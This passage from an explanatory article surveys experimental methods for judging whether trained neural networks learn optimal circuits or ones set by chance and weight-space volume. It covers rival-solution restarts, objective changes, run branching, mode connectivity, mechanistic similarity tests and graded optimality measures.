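If we can calculate the optimum, as for the margin in modular addition, we can measure how far each trained network falls short. But a gap may only mean that training hasn't finished. For a linear classifier, the gap in the margin can shrink by as little as a quarter between steps 1,000 and 10,000. But the two-neuron ReLU network that reaches half the best margin would keep its gap however long it trained. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to measure the gap at several points during training and compare its decline with the predicted rate.

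A network can also look suboptimal if the researcher measures weight size the wrong way, for example by using the sum of squared weights for a classifier trained with Adam.

Even a small gap between a network and the optimum has to be compared with the gap for other networks that fit the data. Reaching 90% of the maximum margin is impressive if most of those networks reach 20%, but not if most reach 95%.

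### Starting from a rival solution

Researchers can test a rival circuit by starting training from it. They can build the rival by hand or by training on different data, then continue with the original recipe and see whether the network keeps it, gradually drifts away or abruptly switches to another solution. Ideally, they also start runs from the supposed optimum. If networks move from the rival to the optimum but never back, training favors the optimum. If networks stay at whichever solution they started from, the starting point determines the outcome.

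Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) did a related experiment with image classifiers in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They added a small box to many of the training images, whose position indicated the correct label. After the networks had learned to rely on the box, the researchers continued training them on images without boxes.

In one test, 60% of the original training images had a box whose position indicated the class, and later training used 2,500 images without boxes at a medium learning rate. Afterwards, the network classified 76% of box-free images correctly, but it had kept its old mechanism of using the box to choose a label. Accuracy fell to 24% when the box was in a random position, and when the box indicated one class but the picture showed another, the network chose the box's class 83% of the time.

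This result leaves open whether training favors one of the two mechanisms. The new images contained no boxes, so a network that would rely on a box if one were present had no higher loss than a network that wouldn't. Starting from a rival mechanism is informative only if the rival performs worse on the data used for the continued training.

The learning rate also matters. In another experiment, networks that continued training at a high learning rate stopped relying on the box. But a high learning rate can damage so much of what a network has learned that continued training resembles training from scratch.

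In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) trained copies of the language model BERT to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Some copies did well on pairs where a change in word order altered the meaning, and others did not. With more training, some of the weaker copies near the boundary between the two groups drifted towards the better group, while copies near the centre of either group became more firmly part of it.

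Gatmiry and colleagues trained 775 sorting networks for longer, and none switched algorithms. This is only weak evidence for chance, because the learning rate was falling during the extra training, and smaller updates make a switch less likely. The networks might also have been at local optima, which training can't easily leave even if it favours a better solution elsewhere.

### Changing the objective

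If a circuit is optimal for some objective, changing the objective should change the circuit in a predictable way. In the network that multiplies its input by 4 through two weights, for example, penalising both weights favours one pair of values, while penalising hidden activity and the second weight favours another. We can switch between these penalties during training and check whether the weights move from one pair to the other and back.

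We can learn more about why a training recipe produced a circuit by removing part of the recipe than by adding a penalty, which shows only that training can respond to the penalty. For example, when Schiffman switched off weight decay, his modular-addition networks stopped gaining frequencies.

The timing of the change matters because a penalty can affect the course of training as well as the ranking of solutions. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that weight decay and Adam both made image classifiers more sensitive to small disturbances during training. A penalty present from the start could therefore change which solution a run reaches without making that solution any better. Schiffman avoided this problem by making the change only after the networks had solved the task.

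### Searching for rivals at equal loss

A circuit is optimal only if no other circuit with the same loss scores higher on the stated objective, so finding a single better one refutes the claim that it is optimal. Failing to find one is weaker evidence, because the search may have missed one.

Researchers can look for alternative solutions by sampling random weights. They can also penalise activity that resembles that of a known solution, as in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*.

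Lubana and colleagues searched in weight space instead. They trained on box-free images while raising the loss at points on the straight line between the new and old weights. They also encouraged the network to respond similarly to images with and without boxes. In the test where 60% of the original images had boxes, the new network almost completely ignored them. When the box and the picture indicated different classes, it chose the box's class only 9% of the time, about the 10% expected by chance with ten classes.

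On images with informative boxes, this rival network scored 72%, while a network given ordinary continued training scored 98%, so the two did not have equal loss on the original data. The rival, which ignores the box, is better only when the box becomes unreliable.

Averaging the weights of trained networks can also produce competing solutions. Juneja and colleagues trained copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some copies relied on shared words, which would lead them to accept "The pilot thanked the nurse" as following from "The nurse thanked the pilot". Averaging the weights of two such copies gave a lower loss on sentences designed to expose this shortcut than either copy had alone. Training had therefore missed nearby solutions with a lower loss on those sentences, although their accuracy was not consistently higher.

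An alternative circuit found by training with a penalty may have a higher loss only because training sacrificed some accuracy to reduce the penalty. Removing the penalty and continuing to train would make the comparison fairer and show whether the circuit is stable.

### Branching a run

To find out when chance settles the outcome, researchers can copy a partly trained network and finish training the copies with different data orders. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, did this with image classifiers. They compared the finished copies by mixing their weights:

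θ(α) = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two copies, and α runs from 0 to 1. Frankle and colleagues measured the error of 30 evenly spaced mixtures. The barrier is the highest error along this line minus the average error of the two copies. They counted the copies as having reached the same region if the barrier was below 2 percentage points.

| Network | Images | Share of training before the outcome was fixed |
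|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 0% |
| VGG-16 | Small photographs | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | Small photographs | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | Large photographs | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | Large photographs | 20% |

When copies of the larger networks branched at the start of training, the worst mixtures did no better than random guessing. Copies that branched later had less time to move apart, which could explain why they agreed. Frankle and colleagues tested this by giving copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training run after the split, and the results were practically the same.

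This is evidence that an ordinary run doesn't keep sampling the whole weight space in proportion to volume. If it did, networks that branched after 3% of training would still often end in different regions. But volume could determine which region a network enters early in training.

Kwok and colleagues measured how small a disturbance can change the outcome of training. They trained two copies of a network on identical data in the same order, but slightly changed the weights of one copy. At the start of training, changing a single weight reliably led to a large barrier between the finished copies. The same change had a much smaller effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only disturbances about a tenth as large as the starting weights had any effect.

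The two copies could end in different regions but still run the same algorithm, so sensitivity to a single weight doesn't mean that chance picks the circuit. Agreement between late branches doesn't show that the circuit is an accident either, because the run may have settled early on the best solution.

We could get a clearer answer by branching a sorting network's training at many points and using ablation to identify the algorithm each branch learns. Gatmiry and colleagues leave open whether the final algorithm can be predicted early in training. Juneja and colleagues suggest that barriers between partly trained copies of BERT could indicate early which shortcut each copy will use.

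### Do two networks share a mechanism?

All these experiments depend on being able to tell whether two networks have learned the same solution. One procedure has four steps:

1. Test both networks on inputs that should separate the suspected mechanisms, such as images with misleading boxes.
2. Reorder the neurons of one network to match the other's as closely as possible.
3. Measure the barrier on the straight line between their weights.
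4. Compare their internal activity with that of variants known to share each network's mechanism.

Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically similar if both still perform well after the same changes to their inputs. For example, two classifiers that rely on shape should both still work when the background changes. The result depends on which changes we test, so two sorting networks may look similar when we shuffle their lists but different when we reduce the gaps between the numbers.

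We reorder the neurons because their arbitrary order can create a barrier by itself. Suppose two networks compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but their neurons are in opposite orders. The incoming weights are (1, −1) in one and (−1, 1) in the other, so they average to (0, 0), and the averaged network outputs zero for every input. If we swap the second network's neurons, the two networks become identical and the barrier disappears.

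Matching becomes much harder with thousands of neurons. When Kwok and colleagues matched the neurons of their branched networks, the barriers did not shrink. They argue that the networks had therefore learned different functions, but acknowledge that a better match might exist.

Even with the neurons in the best order, a barrier may come from another symmetry. A ReLU neuron with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 is equivalent to one with weights of 10 and 0.1. Averaging the two gives weights of 5.5 and 0.55, so for positive inputs the averaged neuron's output is about three times too large.

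Lubana and colleagues conjectured that if a barrier remains after accounting for all such symmetries, the networks must use different mechanisms. They proved this for a simple network with one hidden layer and found supporting evidence in larger ones.

Juneja and colleagues found further support in a sentence task, where copies of BERT that differed only in the order of the training data and the starting weights of the final layer formed two groups with barriers between them. Copies in the larger group tended to use shortcuts based on grammatical structure, while those in the smaller group treated sentences more like unordered sets of words. On sentences designed to expose the word-matching shortcut, a copy's group predicted its performance much better than the flatness of the loss around it did.

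The groups were based on the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier between any two points on the line. This is a stricter measure than the barrier between the two ends. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points are 0.6, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6. There is no barrier between the ends, because every point between them has a lower loss. But there is a barrier of 0.1 between the second and fourth points, so the convexity gap is 0.1.

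Two networks can use different mechanisms even when no loss barrier separates them. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal during training, and the right answer is their common value. A linear network with weights (1, 0) uses only x₁, and one with weights (0, 1) uses only x₂. Every weighted average of these two sets of weights has zero training loss, but the two networks give different answers when x₁ and x₂ differ.

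Curved low-loss paths are even weaker evidence. Lubana and colleagues proved that if a network has enough spare weights, such a path connects any two solutions, even if they use different mechanisms. In practice, they found simple curved paths between networks that relied on the box and networks that did not.

Sun and Toneva compare the internal activity of two trained networks without first working out what algorithm either one runs. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To apply this definition, they find the components of each network that do not contribute to the task. They then change or remove these components to create variants of each network, which should leave its algorithm intact.

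In each round, they take two variants of A and one of B. They record 1 if the first variant of A resembles the other variant of A at least as closely as it resembles the variant of B, and 0 otherwise. They then do the same with A and B exchanged. If s is the total after n rounds, the score, which they call congruity, is

1 − |s/n − 1|

If the networks are indistinguishable, about half the comparisons give 1, so s/n and the score are both close to 1. If variants of the same network are always closer, s/n is 2 and the score is 0. With 14 ones in 20 comparisons over ten rounds, the score is 0.6.

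Sun and Toneva applied this test to GPT-2 and Pythia models that identify indirect objects. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Earlier studies also found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. However, models in the same family also have similar architectures and training data, which could raise the scores within a family. The test also depends on having found the right circuit, because the variants change only what lies outside it. Chen and colleagues' two GPT-2 circuits for this task shared few edges, so the choice of circuit could affect the result.

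### Optimality as a matter of degree

A trained network could be far better than most of its rivals without being the best. Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, developed a test for biological neurons that can measure this. It begins with a proposed utility U, a score that is higher for better solutions. The test then treats the parameters θ, such as connection strengths, as if they came from a distribution that favours high utility:

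P(θ) ∝ exp(βU(θ))

If β is zero, all parameter values are equally likely. As β grows, the distribution concentrates on the values with the highest utility. The posterior from singular learning theory has the same form, with the negative loss as the utility and the number of examples as β.

Suppose that three circuits fit the data equally well and take up equal amounts of weight space, and that we train ten networks.

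| Circuit | Utility | Networks that learned it | Expected share, β = 0 | Expected share, β = 1.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 33% | 62% |
| B | 0.5 | 3 | 33% | 27% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 33% | 12% |

The ten networks have an average utility of 0.75. The value of β that makes these results most likely is 1.67, because it gives the same expected average. If β were zero, ten networks would reach an average of at least 0.75 only about 4% of the time. This is some evidence that training favours higher utility, but it does not always find the optimum.

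The size of β depends on the units of U, so Młynarski and colleagues also report a normalised utility, which is 0 for the average of random solutions and 1 for the best possible solution. Choosing at random among the three circuits gives an average utility of 0.5, so the ten networks score (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

For real neurons, researchers have to infer the parameters from limited recordings. The full test therefore considers all the parameter values that could have produced the data. It compares how probable the data are under the best positive β and under β = 0, and uses simulations to find how large a difference chance would produce. With plentiful data, researchers can just check how the utility of the measured parameters ranks among the utilities of random ones. This shortcut suits artificial networks, whose weights we can read directly.

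Młynarski and colleagues applied the shortcut to 250 neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. The proposed utility was sparseness, which is high when a neuron responds strongly to a few natural images and weakly to most. They found that 204 of the neurons scored higher than 95% of randomly generated ones, when we would expect only 12 or 13 to do so by chance. The normalised utility was 0.69 overall, but it was 0.94 for the largest group, which had 135 neurons, and about zero for a group of 20. Some neurons may therefore serve another purpose, or be useful only in combination with others.

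The choice of random solutions affects the result. If we add a fourth circuit with a utility of −1 to the example, the average utility of a random choice drops to 0.125. The normalised utility of the same ten networks then rises from 0.5 to 0.71, although none of them learned the new circuit. Random solutions used to judge trained networks should fit the data as well as those networks do. Otherwise almost any working network would look highly optimised.

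The baseline also determines whether the test can separate optimality from volume. Suppose circuits A, B and C occupy 60%, 30% and 10% of the weight space that fits the data. Weights drawn at random from that space would then produce the observed counts on average, and with these volumes as the baseline, the best estimate of β would be zero. A positive β is evidence against the volume hypothesis only if the baseline accounts for these volumes.

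### Choosing the objective in advance

A circuit is more likely to look optimal if we choose the utility after seeing the circuit. In the example with equal volumes, there are six ways to assign the utilities 1, 0.5 and 0 to the three circuits. If we fix the assignment in advance, the probability of getting an average utility of at least 0.75 by chance is about 4%. If we give the highest utility to whichever circuit was most common and the lowest to the least common, the probability rises to 18%.

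Adjustable parameters have a similar effect. Młynarski and colleagues tested whether 117 cells in rat retinas save effort by responding mainly to unexpected changes in light. They fitted a separate timescale to each cell, since the theory does not specify one, and found a normalised utility of 0.85. When they compared the cells with the best possible response at any timescale, the utility was 0.74. They warn that a more flexible utility makes it easier to claim that a system is optimal.

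They also tested a rival utility, how accurately the cells track the current brightness. The estimate of β was negative, meaning the cells did this worse than random ones would. This makes the original claim more convincing, because it shows that the same method can reject a plausible objective.

Searching for the objective that best matches a circuit can still be useful. *Bayesian efficient coding* does this for neurons in the early visual system by calculating the best code under each of several loss functions and checking which code most resembles the measured responses. But the data used to choose an objective can't also test it independently. For artificial networks, researchers can choose the objective using networks trained from some random seeds and test it on networks trained from others, or predict how the circuit will change under a new penalty before training with that penalty.
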